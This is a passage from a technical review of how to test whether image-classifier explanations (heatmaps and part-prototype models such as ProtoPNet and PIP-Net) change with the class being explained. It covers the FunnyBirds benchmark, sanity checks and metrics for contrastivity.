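The answer depends on the foil. When Goyal and colleagues used a different photograph of the same foil species, the best cell to replace in the original stayed the same 78% of the time, compared with only 42% when they changed the foil species.

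However, the program swaps regions of the feature map, not of the photograph. The edited grid of numbers flips the decision, but there may be no real photograph that corresponds to that grid. The swaps can also be hard to interpret. The two regions showed the same body part only 20% of the time, and in one example the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) addresses this by swapping only matching parts, such as a beak for a beak, and by using several photographs of the foil. Its explanations were 27% more consistent in matching parts than those of a competing method.

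Nauta and Seifert suggest that part-prototype models make such a search unnecessary, because the prototypes are already the regions that separate the classes. That is plausible for finding *which* parts matter. A ProtoPNet can also give the exact distance at which its decision flips, as in the sparrow example, but it doesn't show what a head at that distance would look like. A swap at least shows a real part from a bird of the other species.

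### What the swaps taught people

Goyal and colleagues tested whether their explanations could teach people to tell birds apart. In each session, a participant practised on nine photographs of two unfamiliar species and then classified five more without help. The groups differed only in the feedback they received after a mistake in practice. The 26 participants, all graduate students in machine learning, each did about six sessions.

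| Feedback after a mistake | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 71.09% |
| "Wrong", with a heatmap for the predicted species | 74.29% |
| "Wrong", with the swapped regions | 78.77% |

These differences are in the expected direction, but they are weak evidence. Researchers usually require 95% confidence to call a difference significant. The advantage of the swaps reached 87% confidence over no explanation and 51% over the heatmap, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one with the heatmap about half the time. In a smaller test with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 72.4% with the swaps and 61.7% without. Nauta and Seifert call the study's results promising and cite it as showing that counterfactuals help people learn, but the study can't establish that by itself.

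*SCOUT* (2020) describes a similar experiment with better controls and two harder species. Learners saw only the highlighted regions, with everything else darkened, so they couldn't use clues from the rest of the bird. They reached 95% accuracy with regions from SCOUT's own counterfactual method, 60% with random regions and 77% with the whole photograph. The whole photograph is the fairer comparison, because random regions may hide the features that separate the species. The result supports showing people the regions that distinguish two classes, but not Goyal and colleagues' method of finding them.

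Both experiments tested whether people had learned about birds. Someone could learn to recognise a warbler from these regions and still be unable to predict how the model would classify a new photograph.

### Are these models contrastive by design?

Nauta and Seifert argue that the explanations part-prototype models give are contrastive. In these models, the explanation is the calculation that produced the decision. A different decision must come from a different calculation, so it must have a different explanation.

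This is true of the scores, because ProtoPNet would put two photographs in the same class if they had exactly the same similarity to every prototype. But people look mainly at the patches, which can look the same even when the scores differ.

The sparrow example shows how this can happen. The model chooses "sparrow" if the squared distance to the finch head is 0.074 and "finch" if it is 0.072. The two explanations would contain the same four prototypes, probably matched to the same places in the photograph, with nearly identical similarities. They differ as much as the argument requires, but a user could hardly tell them apart without adding up the numbers.

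Some prototypes also look alike. Nauta and Seifert report an earlier finding that over 200 prototypes in a ProtoPNet were identical or visually similar, which is more than a tenth if the bird model had its usual 2,000. Zhu, Fan and colleagues complain in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that prototypes usually focus on repetitive and redundant concepts. How much this harms the contrast depends on whether the duplicates belong to the same class. Two identical sparrow heads only make the explanation longer, but if a sparrow head and a finch head looked the same, the user would have no visible reason for the decision.

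Even a distinctive patch can be misleading. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, ask what a patch with a white pelican's head and beak represents. It could be the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape, and each would imply a different counterfactual. To find out, they alter the colour, shape, texture, contrast or saturation of a photograph and measure how far its similarity to the prototype falls:

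$$\text{importance} = \text{similarity before} - \text{similarity after}.$$

For one green patch from a spotted catbird, the match depended on the dotted texture, not the hue. A user who saw the patch might reasonably but wrongly conclude that a bird of another colour would have been a poor match.

The *PIP-Net* paper includes a broader check of what prototypes represent. Nauta and colleagues measured how often the ten patches that best matched each prototype showed the same body part. The average was 46% for ProtoPNet, 14% for ProtoTree and 93% for the better version of PIP-Net. ProtoTree's low figure makes it risky to describe one of its branches as "this part was missing". A prototype with a low figure may still be meaningful, since "anything bright blue" is a clear concept but not a body part.

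*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these models, lists three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its final calculation is simple, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The first two are part of the design, and Nauta and Seifert's argument relies only on them. The third depends on training, so researchers have to check it for each model. They also have to measure target sensitivity, because the design guarantees different scores but not different pictures.

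### Evidence from what is missing

A model can also use the absence of something as evidence. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron *encodes the absence* of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. One of their examples is a classifier that recognises an Irish setter partly because the photograph contains no snout from another breed. An ordinary heatmap can't show this because it can only mark regions of the photograph, and the other snout isn't there.

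They argue that a swap doesn't solve the problem, because replacing a setter's snout with a spaniel's both removes a setter feature and adds a spaniel feature. If the decision changes, the model may have relied on the presence of the setter's snout, the absence of the spaniel's, or both.

The small ProtoPNet shows how these effects can mix. Suppose a swap replaces the bird's head, raising the squared distance to the sparrow head from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowering the distance to the finch head from 0.5 to 0.2. The decision changes to "finch", which now scores 1.12 against 1.06 for "sparrow". Neither change in distance would have been enough alone. The sparrow score falls by 1.28, of which 0.93 comes from losing the sparrow-like head and 0.35 from gaining a finch-like one. A reader can calculate this split from ProtoPNet's weights and similarities, but not from the swap and the new label alone.

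This is an advantage of prototype models, but it applies only to the last step of the calculation. PIP-Net's final layer has no negative weights, so a finch part can't directly lower the sparrow score there. The network that produces the presence scores isn't restricted in this way, so a "sparrow head" prototype could respond less strongly when a finch's beak is visible. The scoring sheet would show only a lower presence score for the sparrow head.

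Hesse and colleagues look for absences in ordinary classifiers by computing a heatmap for one class on photographs of other classes. If the heatmap for "Irish setter" gives a negative value to the snout in a photograph of a spaniel, the absence of such a snout may be part of the evidence for a setter. They caution that heatmaps are noisy and that a negative region isn't proof. A direct test would be to add the spaniel's snout to a photograph of a setter, without covering the setter's own, and check whether the setter score falls.

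## Testing whether an explanation changes with the class

Target sensitivity is how much the explanations for two classes differ. Researchers tested it first for heatmaps and later for part-prototype models. The methods and many of the problems in the later tests come from the work on heatmaps.

### Which measure and which classes

Suppose a method makes a heatmap for "sparrow", and we add up the importance it gives to each of four parts of the bird. The table compares these totals with those from two possible heatmaps for "finch". One is a faint copy of the sparrow heatmap, and the other ranks the parts in the opposite order.

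| | Sparrow | Finch, faint copy | Finch, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 80 | 8 | 20 |
| Wing | 60 | 6 | 40 |
| Tail | 40 | 4 | 60 |
| Feet | 20 | 2 | 80 |
| $L_1$ distance from sparrow | – | 180 | 160 |
| $L_2$ distance from sparrow | – | 98.6 | 89.4 |
| Rank correlation with sparrow | – | 1 | −1 |
| Overlap of the top two parts | – | 100% | 0% |

By either distance, the faint copy is the more different of the two, although it highlights the same parts in the same order. Rank correlation and overlap avoid this mistake. The distances also avoid it if the experimenter first scales every map to the same total, which reduces the faint copy's distance to zero. The catalogue from DFKI also lists *structural similarity*, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small areas in two images.

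The choice of classes matters as much. Researchers have compared the likeliest class with the least likely one, a random one, or the runner-up. The test is easiest to pass with the least likely class, because the two classes, such as dog and spider, have little in common. The runner-up is probably closest to what users ask about, since people rarely wonder why the model didn't choose an implausible class.

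In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) used the easy comparison. They compared heatmaps for the most and least likely classes in 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. For one photograph, these classes were a breed of corgi and a black widow spider. Because the picture contained no spider, they reasoned that the spider heatmap should be uninformative and its correlation with the corgi heatmap close to zero.

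Guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation, which both trace a class score backwards through the network, had correlations close to 1 at every layer. A contrastive version of excitation backpropagation came closest to 0. Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions whose features raise the class score, had a negative correlation.

Most measures count a negative correlation between two heatmaps as a large difference, but that difference can be uninformative. If the spider heatmap were the corgi heatmap with its signs reversed, anyone could work it out from the corgi heatmap, and it would add nothing about which features the model uses to recognize a spider.

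### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the model

Rebuffi and colleagues based their test partly on the *sanity checks* that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. ("Saliency map" is another name for a heatmap.) One of these checks uses random labels:

1. Train a model normally, on images with their true labels.
2. Shuffle the labels so that they have nothing to do with the images, and train a second model of the same design on them.
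3. Explain the same test images with both models and compare the heatmaps.

The second model can memorise its training images but does no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces the same heatmap for both models, the heatmap can't explain how the first model connects images with labels. The other check replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, to see whether the heatmap breaks down.

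According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed both checks. For a picture of a handwritten zero, most methods produced much the same heatmap whether the model was trained on true or random labels. The result also depended on the measure, since some numerical scores distinguished between maps that looked very similar.

Target sensitivity tests change the class instead of the model, as these checks do. A method can pass one kind of test and fail the other. If it highlighted everything the network responded to, its heatmaps would change greatly when the experimenter scrambled the weights, but they would be the same for "sparrow" and "finch".

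Passing a sanity check also proves little. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Failing may also prove less than it seems, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of the random-weights check depend on the data. If an image contains only a zero on an empty background, a method has little else to highlight, so similar heatmaps for trained and random models can be expected. The paper therefore used images with several objects, where one model identified the digit and another the shape. The heatmaps then marked the object that determined the label and looked unlike those from a random model. Guided backpropagation, which had done badly in the original check, passed this one.

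### Why some methods lose the class

Sixt and colleagues found a mathematical reason for some of the failures in *When Explanations Lie* (2019). The methods they studied start with a vector $s_c$ that picks out class $c$ and pass its "relevance" back through the layers. Each layer multiplies it by a matrix, so the heatmap is

$$h_c = W_1 W_2 \cdots W_k\, s_c.$$

If the matrices contain no negative numbers, their product approaches a rank-1 matrix, $u v^\top$. The heatmap is then $u\,(v^\top s_c)$, where $v^\top s_c is a single number, so every class gets the same pattern $u$ and only its brightness varies. Programs usually normalise heatmaps before displaying them, which removes even that difference.

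To see how fast this can happen, suppose there are two regions, and each layer keeps two-thirds of each region's relevance in place and moves the rest to the other. The explanation for "sparrow" starts with all its relevance on the head, and the one for "finch" starts with all its relevance on the wing.

| Layers passed | Sparrow: head, wing | Finch: head, wing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
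| 1 | 67%, 33% | 33%, 67% |
| 2 | 56%, 44% | 44%, 56% |
| 5 | 50.2%, 49.8% | 49.8%, 50.2% |

After five layers, nobody could tell the two maps apart, although they started with nothing in common.

Sixt and colleagues tested whether this happens in real networks by measuring how similar the signals for different starting points became at each layer. On two standard image networks, every method of this type they analysed except DeepLIFT lost the information about the class. Some settings of another method also kept this information, but their heatmaps were noisy. They conclude that a method needs negative relevance scores to keep the classes apart.

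### The two likeliest classes

In 2025, most of the heatmap methods in common use still had trouble with the harder comparison. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, explain the likeliest class and the runner-up for each photograph, keep the 5% of pixels that each heatmap marks as most important, and compute

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of pixels in both top 5\% sets}}{\text{number of pixels in one top 5\% set}}.$$

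A method passes on a given network if a statistical test shows that its median overlap is below 50%. This threshold is lenient, as they acknowledge, because two unrelated heatmaps would share only about 5% of their top pixels.

They tested five existing methods from the Grad-CAM family and their own new method, also called CASE, on photographs that the networks had classified correctly. The table shows the results on ImageNet.

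| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| AblationCAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| ScoreCAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The existing methods passed in 10 of 20 cases, and five of those passes were on DenseNet. Most of the DenseNet passes depended on which layer the heatmaps came from. When Williamson and colleagues switched from the last convolutional layer to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, all the existing methods except ScoreCAM failed. For a typical class, fewer than 20 channels (separate feature detectors) were active in the convolutional layer, compared with about 1,050 in the normalisation layer. Williamson and colleagues suggest that a few selective channels keep the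 classes distinct, while activity across many channels makes them harder to distinguish.

The results show which methods are below the threshold but not by how much. With hundreds of photographs, a median overlap of 45% and one of 5% could both have a p-value below 0.0001. A high overlap isn't always a fault. If a model identifies both sparrows and finches by their beaks, both heatmaps should mark the beak.

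CASE passes everywhere largely because of how it works. It starts with the *gradient* $g$, which records how strongly each feature raises the score of the class. It then averages the gradients of the three classes that the model most often confuses with this one, and removes the part of $g$ that points in the direction of that average $\bar g$:

$$g_{\text{CASE}} = g - \frac{g \cdot \bar g}{\lVert \bar g \rVert^2}\,\bar g.$$

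Suppose the sparrow score responds to a streaked breast with strength 4 and to a small beak with strength 3, while the confused classes respond to these features with average strengths of 0 and 5. The formula turns (4, 3) into (4, 0). The heatmap for "sparrow" then marks only the breast, although the beak also contributed to the score.

A method that deletes shared evidence will naturally do well on a test that penalises shared evidence. Williamson and colleagues therefore also checked fidelity by hiding the top 5% of pixels and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. On three of the networks, no other method caused a significantly larger fall than CASE. On VGG, the average fall was 0.132 for CASE, 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for ScoreCAM, and both differences were significant. (The paper's text counts Grad-CAM++ as a third method that beat CASE there, but its average fall was only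 0.102.)

The VGG result makes sense, because hiding a bird's whole head may lower the model's confidence in "sparrow" more than hiding the one mark that distinguishes it from a finch. The head helps someone who wants to know what the model relied on, but they need the mark to understand why it didn't choose "finch".

### When the difference is noise, or the wrong one

Random heatmaps for different classes would also overlap very little, so target sensitivity means little unless the explanation is also stable. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maeß, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) treats stability and target sensitivity as separate factors of explanation quality. It breaks an explanation method's outcomes down mathematically into independent patterns and uses these to measure both factors. In experiments on handwritten digits and ImageNet, two popular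 measures only partly captured the trade-off between the factors: *pixel-flipping*, which removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the model's output, and entropy, which reflects how spread out the heatmap is.

An experimenter can allow for noise without the full analysis by comparing heatmaps for the same class on almost identical photographs. If two "sparrow" heatmaps differ from each other as much as the "sparrow" and "finch" heatmaps do, the difference between the "sparrow" and "finch" heatmaps is no evidence of target sensitivity.

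Even when the difference between two classes' heatmaps is stable, it can mark the wrong regions. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated an experiment that tests for this. They used a network that identifies bird species and chose photographs where the second most likely species, the runner-up, had a probability above 10%. In each photograph, they kept only the regions that the heatmap marked as positive for the runner-up and blurred the rest. If those regions favour the runner-up, its probability relative to the top class should rise. They also tried keeping only the negative regions, which should make it fall.

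One study compared plain Grad-CAM with a contrastive version that subtracts the heatmaps of the other classes, each weighted by the probability the model assigns to that class.

| What remains visible | Plain Grad-CAM | Contrastive Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Regions positive for the runner-up | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Regions negative for the runner-up | 0.402 | 0.199 |

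With the contrastive version, keeping only the positive regions put the runner-up class ahead, and keeping only the negative ones pushed it further behind. With plain Grad-CAM, the runner-up's relative probability rose whichever regions were kept. Blurring may explain much of that rise, because a model tends to give two classes relative probabilities near 0.5 when the features that distinguish them are blurred. Both plain Grad-CAM results moved toward 0.5 without reaching it.

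Eriksson and colleagues also found that the plain heatmaps for the top two classes differed mostly in intensity, like the faint copy of the sparrow map, so a distance measure without scaling could have given them a good score. The contrastive heatmaps for the two classes were nearly the same with the signs reversed. The subtraction should produce this result when two classes share most of the probability, so here too a large difference doesn't show that the heatmaps are good. The evidence for the contrastive version comes from the blurring test, though blurred photographs are unlike anything the network saw in training.

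### Artificial birds with known parts

To know which parts *should* separate two classes, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, drew the birds themselves. Each cartoon bird has five parts, and each part comes in several variants:

| Part | Beak | Eyes | Feet | Tail | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants | 4 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 6 |

These 26 variants can be combined in 2,592 ways, and 50 randomly chosen combinations serve as the species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

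The program can also redraw any bird without its beak or tail. Because the training images include birds with missing parts, removing a part is a fair way to find out what the model relies on. Blacking out part of a photograph instead produces an image unlike those the model learned from, so the model's output may be hard to interpret.

To measure target sensitivity, Hesse and colleagues choose two species, A and B, that each share exactly two parts with the bird in the image. The two pairs don't overlap. For example, the bird might have A's beak and wings, B's tail and feet, and eyes that neither has. The bird belongs to neither species, so the test compares explanations for two foils. The explanation for A should give the beak and wings more importance than the explanation for B does, and the tail and feet less.

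Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the two explanations, and let $I_A(e)$ and $I_B(e)$ be the total importance that an explanation $e$ gives to the parts shared with A and with B. Over $N$ images,

$$\text{TS} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[I_A(e_A) > I_A(e_B)\big] + \mathbf{1}\big[I_B(e_B) > I_B(e_A)\big]\Big).$$

Each image is worth two half-points. The test includes an image only if removing A's parts lowers the model's score for A more than removing B's parts does, and removing B's parts lowers its score for B more than removing A's parts does. This keeps an explanation from losing points because the model didn't use the parts it was supposed to.

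### What a random explanation would score

Suppose an explanation assigned importance at random. Then $I_A(e_A)$ and $I_A(e_B)$ would be two draws from the same distribution, and either would be equally likely to be the larger. The first comparison would succeed half the time, and so would the second. The expected score is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac12+\frac12\right) = \frac12.$$

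With 500 images there are at most 1,000 comparisons. If they are independent, a random explanation will usually score between 0.47 and 0.53. The range is wider if fewer images qualify.

A score of 0.5 doesn't have to come from a random method, as these examples show:

| Pair of explanations | A's parts: in $e_A$, in $e_B$ | B's parts: in $e_A$, in $e_B$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each favours the right parts | 7, 4 | 5, 6 | 1 |
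| Each favours the wrong parts | 4, 7 | 6, 5 | 0 |
| Identical | 7, 7 | 5, 5 | 0 |
| $e_B$ is a brighter copy of $e_A$ | 7, 14 | 5, 10 | 0.5 |

When a method's explanations differ only in intensity, the brighter copy wins one comparison and loses the other, so the method scores 0.5, the same as chance. Identical explanations score 0 because a tie doesn't count as a success. Explanations that often tie can therefore score below 0.5 without favouring the wrong parts.

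Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The table gives some of the target sensitivity scores for three networks. One of them, ViT, is a *transformer*, a type of network that compares all the patches of an image with one another.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients, without signs | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
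| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Integrated Gradients adds up how the class score responds as the image fades in from a blank one. It did worse on all three networks when Hesse and colleagues removed the minus signs from its heatmaps, which agrees with the finding that negative relevance helps to keep classes apart. RISE hides random parts of the image and records the output. Grad-CAM was excellent on one network and no better than chance on another, so its score must also depend on the network.

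BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, scored highest, at 0.99. LIME and Rollout have zeros in the published results, but only because the test doesn't apply to them. LIME marks pixels as important or unimportant without measuring how important they are, and Rollout can't explain a particular class.

Retraining the same network changed the scores by 0.002 to 0.071, so a difference of a few hundredths between two methods may be due to chance.

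Because the parts were known, Hesse and colleagues could also check Goyal and colleagues' method of swapping regions between photographs. When two birds were shown from the same viewpoint and differed in only one part, one sensible swap should have been enough. The method made an average of 1.65 swaps that paired different parts, such as an eye with a neck.

### Three scores for one model

ProtoPNet scored 0.46, the worst of any method the test could measure apart from those zeros. A random explanation would score about the same, which appears to contradict the claim that part-prototype models are contrastive by design.

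Hesse and colleagues scored heatmaps and prototypes differently. For a heatmap, they added up the values inside each part of the bird. For ProtoPNet, they took the box around each matching patch, filled it with the prototype's similarity times its weight for the class, and added up the boxes. Importance outside the boxes was zero. If neither class had a box on the beak or wings, the comparison was a tie, which counted as a failure. Ties in 8% of comparisons would be enough to lower a random explanation's score to 0.46.

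In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) argued that boxes show too crudely what the model found. One box in their example covers nearly the whole bird, so the eyes get an importance of 333 when they should get 0. They replaced the boxes with *similarity maps*, which show how well each location matches the prototype. They then multiplied each map by its prototype's weight and added the results.

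While checking their work, they also discovered an error in the published FunnyBirds code. They fixed it and scored the original model again, first with boxes and then with similarity maps:

| | Target sensitivity | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, original code | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Boxes, corrected code | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Similarity maps, corrected code | 0.64 | 0.83 |

Correctness here measures whether removing the parts that the explanation ranks highest lowers the class score the most. The correction changed correctness far more than it changed target sensitivity. All three rows describe the same trained model, which has 94% accuracy, so none of the improvement comes from better prototypes.

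However, the similarity maps scored lower than the boxes on three of the four measures of whether an explanation includes all the relevant parts. For example, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.84 when only the parts marked as important stayed in the image. Opłatek and colleagues attribute this to the size of the boxes, which cover so much that they rarely leave out anything relevant.

They consider similarity maps closer to how ProtoPNet works, which is only partly true because the model uses only the best-matching location for each prototype. If a sparrow prototype matches the head with a similarity of 2.4 and the tail with 2.3, the map highlights both, although the tail contributed nothing to the score. The box shows only one location, but it marks everything inside it as equally important.

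### Different backbones and newer models

Opłatek and colleagues also compared three *backbones*, the networks that turn the photograph into a feature map before ProtoPNet looks for prototypes. They used their own reimplementation, written before the FunnyBirds code was available, and didn't rerun the comparison with the corrected code. They trained the model three times with each backbone, using different prototype sizes, and used similarity maps throughout.

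| Backbone | Accuracy | Target sensitivity | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93% | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.73 |
| VGG19 | 96% | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.48 |
| DenseNet169 | 97% | 0.67 ± 0.04 | 0.49 |

They conclude that more accurate models give worse explanations, but both of the more accurate backbones did better than ResNet50 on target sensitivity. They suggest that VGG19's advantage may come from its smaller *receptive field*, meaning that each cell of its feature map depends on a smaller area of the photograph. Although VGG19's explanations changed most reliably with the class, they also had the lowest correctness, meaning that they were the worst guide to which parts mattered most.

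Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (*Tell me why*, 2025) put prototypes on top of a *vision foundation model*, a large network that has already learned general visual features from a huge collection of images. They left that network unchanged and trained only a small addition of about a million parameters. They tested the result, ProtoFM, and three earlier prototype models on FunnyBirds. In the table, *consistency* means how reliably a prototype marks the same kind of part across images.

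| Model | Target sensitivity | Consistency | Prototypes per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.64 | 0.55 | 20 |
| ProtoViT | 0.92 | 0.00 | 504 |
| ProtoFM | 0.99 | 0.65 | 6 |

PIP-Net has perfect consistency and no target sensitivity, while ProtoViT has almost the reverse. A prototype that always marks a beak is easy to understand, but it doesn't distinguish two species if the explanations for both rely on it equally.

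Turbé and colleagues take PIP-Net's score of zero as evidence that its prototypes often miss the features that separate the classes. The score may exaggerate the problem. Random explanations would score about 0.5, so a zero suggests a systematic cause, possibly ties. PIP-Net uses only two prototypes for a typical decision, and most of its prototypes have no weight for most classes. For two species that the bird doesn't belong to, both explanations may therefore be empty. Two empty explanations would score 0, although finding no evidence for either species is a reasonable result for such a bird.

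ProtoViT's 0.92 has a different weakness, because the test adds up the contributions of all the model's prototypes, about 504 for each decision, while most models show the user only three or four. A score for the full sum doesn't establish that those few would differ between A and B. Turbé and colleagues propose reporting what share of the class score comes from the displayed prototypes.

ProtoFM also computes its importance map differently. It divides each prototype's contribution to the class score among the image's patches, in proportion to how strongly each patch belongs to that prototype. The values therefore add up exactly to the class score, which isn't true of ProtoPNet's boxes or similarity maps. Part of ProtoFM's lead over ProtoPNet could come from this difference.

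Turbé and colleagues also say that ProtoFM beats all 24 combinations in the original FunnyBirds study, with an average explanation score of 0.92. That average includes accuracy and insensitivity to the background, which Hesse and colleagues left out of theirs. ProtoFM scores 0.88 by the original formula, and BagNet scores 0.90. Both score 0.99 on target sensitivity.

### How much of the score belongs to the model

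The ProtoPNet results allow a rough answer, because some of the comparisons change only one thing.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the code corrected | Model, boxes | 0.46 → 0.56 |
| Boxes replaced by similarity maps | Model, corrected code | 0.56 → 0.64 |
| ResNet50 replaced by VGG19 | Similarity maps, reimplemented code | 0.50 → 0.80 |
| ResNet50 replaced by DenseNet169 | Similarity maps, reimplemented code | 0.50 → 0.67 |

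The score depended more on the backbone, which changed it by as much as 0.30, than on how the prototypes were drawn, which changed it by 0.08. The drawing still matters a great deal for a model with a low score. A random explanation would score 0.5, and ProtoPNet scored 0.06 above that with boxes and 0.14 above it with similarity maps. Someone who saw only the result with boxes could reasonably conclude that ProtoPNet's explanations barely depend on the class.

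The size of the backbone effect is less certain. With a ResNet50 and similarity maps, the original model scored 0.64 in the corrected code, while Opłatek and colleagues' own models averaged 0.50 in their reimplementation. Differences in training or code must explain this gap of 0.14, which is almost as large as the gap between ResNet50 and DenseNet169. The choice between drawing maps and drawing boxes might also matter more for some backbones than for others, but nobody has reported scores for VGG19 or DenseNet169 with boxes.

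Separating these effects would require training each backbone several times and scoring every model with both boxes and similarity maps in the corrected code. The same experiment could include ProtoFM's formula, at least for models where the contributions can be divided among patches, and count ties separately from wrong answers. The 0.64 comes from one ResNet50 model scored with similarity maps, and it can't yet be compared directly with ProtoFM's 0.99.

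## Testing whether prototypes differ in place and identify the class

The FunnyBirds test relies on birds with known, removable parts, which real photographs don't offer. For photographs, Nauta and Seifert proposed in 2023 to look at where in the image a model finds its prototypes. They say a model with perfect target sensitivity should find different prototypes in different places, such as a red beak in one and a long tail in another. They suggest averaging these differences in location over a whole test set.

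### Same place, different bird

That example compares two parts of one bird, but two species often differ in only one part. Suppose one species has a red beak, another has a yellow beak, and they otherwise look alike. Both beak prototypes should match best on the beak, so they belong in the same place, and their difference in color is the contrast a user wants.

| Pair of prototypes | Distance between their places | What the pair offers |
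|---|---|---|
| Red beak, long tail | Large | Two parts, possibly of the same species |
| Red beak, yellow beak | None | The contrast between two species |
| Red beak, red beak again | None | A duplicate |

A distance of zero can therefore mean that a pair is ideal or that it is useless.

This problem can arise even though a bird has only one beak and should match only one of the two prototypes. ProtoPNet computes a best match for every prototype, present or not, and the best match for a yellow beak on a red-beaked bird is probably the red beak. Even if the experimenter counts only strong matches, the test still compares the parts of one explanation with each other, not the explanations for two classes.

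So the distance between the places where prototypes match mostly measures the variety of parts they cover. This is useful because five prototypes that all match the beak leave out the rest of the bird. A test of contrast would instead pick prototypes from two classes that match the same part and measure how different they look.

### Recovering the class from the explanation

Target discriminativeness does involve the classes. For a part-prototype model, the test could go like this:

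1. Run the model on a set of photographs and record each explanation as a row of numbers, with one column for each prototype's similarity score.
2. Train a simple external classifier to predict the class from each row.
3. Give it the rows for new photographs and count how often it names the right class.

Nauta and Seifert also suggest giving the image patches to a neural network, which would have to name either the prototype or the class.

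Explanations should be scored against the class the model predicted, even when that prediction was wrong. If the model classifies a finch as a sparrow, a faithful explanation will point to "sparrow", and scoring against the true species would count that as a failure.

Nauta and Seifert also see the test as a way to shorten explanations. If a prototype doesn't help the external classifier, the model may not need it, and it could be removed. But if two prototypes show identical sparrow heads, each would seem unnecessary because the other supplies the same information, and removing both would lose it.

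Another option is to group the explanations by similarity, without training a classifier, and check whether the groups match the classes. The *silhouette score* is a common measure for this. Let $a$ be an explanation's average distance to the others of its own class and $b$ its average distance to those of the nearest other class. Then

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

If a sparrow explanation is 1 away from the other sparrow explanations and 4 away from the finch ones, it scores 0.75. A score near zero means the classes are mixed together, and a negative score means the explanation is closer to another class than to its own. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) uses this score to judge how cleanly a model's data and prototypes form groups, and an experimenter could score explanations the same way.

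Clustering is less likely than a trained classifier to succeed by relying on one tiny detail, because it isn't trained on which details matter. But it can also miss obvious differences. If explanations vary more with a bird's pose than with its species, clustering may group them by pose.

### What a high score can hide

For ProtoPNet, a linear external classifier is almost certain to do well, because it could learn the weights of the model's last step and make the same decisions. High accuracy would show only that the model bases its decisions on its prototypes, which is true by design.

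The external classifier can also use differences too small for people to notice, like the one that changed the classification to "finch" in the earlier sparrow example. The test is more informative if the external classifier gets only what the user sees, perhaps three patches and rounded scores. An experimenter can also ask people to guess the class.

The format of the explanation may reveal the class. If the program displays only the prototypes that belong to the chosen class, the external classifier can identify the class by checking which columns are filled in, without using the scores. Nauta and Seifert mention a similar leak in tests that hide parts of an image, where the shape of the mask can reveal the class.

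Image patches have a further problem, because a good neural network may recognise a sparrow from almost any piece of one, whether or not the prototype model used that piece. A fair test would include random patches of the same size from the same birds. If the network were right 75% of the time with the prototype patches and 70% with random ones, the choice of patches would account for only 5 percentage points.

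Finally, average accuracy says little about any particular contrast. Suppose there are 200 equally common species, and the external classifier identifies all of them perfectly except sparrows and finches, whose explanations look the same. It guesses between those two and is right half the time. Its accuracy is

$$\frac{198 + 2\times 0.5}{200} = 99.5\%,$$

although the explanations are useless to anyone who asks why the bird is a sparrow rather than a finch. To test that contrast, the experimenter should report accuracy for each pair of fact and foil, or at least for the pairs that the model confuses most.

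### Three models on real photographs

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) implemented the location proposal in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. Their software library, QuanProto, has 22 measures of prototype models. Several of these measure contrastivity, but the library has no external classifier. They applied the library to ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, a relative of ProtoPNet in which classes share a pool of prototypes.

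They used four datasets:

- **Birds:** the standard collection of 200 species, with 11,788 photographs.
- **Cars:** 16,185 photographs of 196 models.
- **NICO:** 12,980 photographs of ten kinds of animal, split so that the backgrounds in the test differ from those in training.
- **AwA2:** 37,322 photographs of animals, in which the models had to identify 49 visible attributes, such as stripes.

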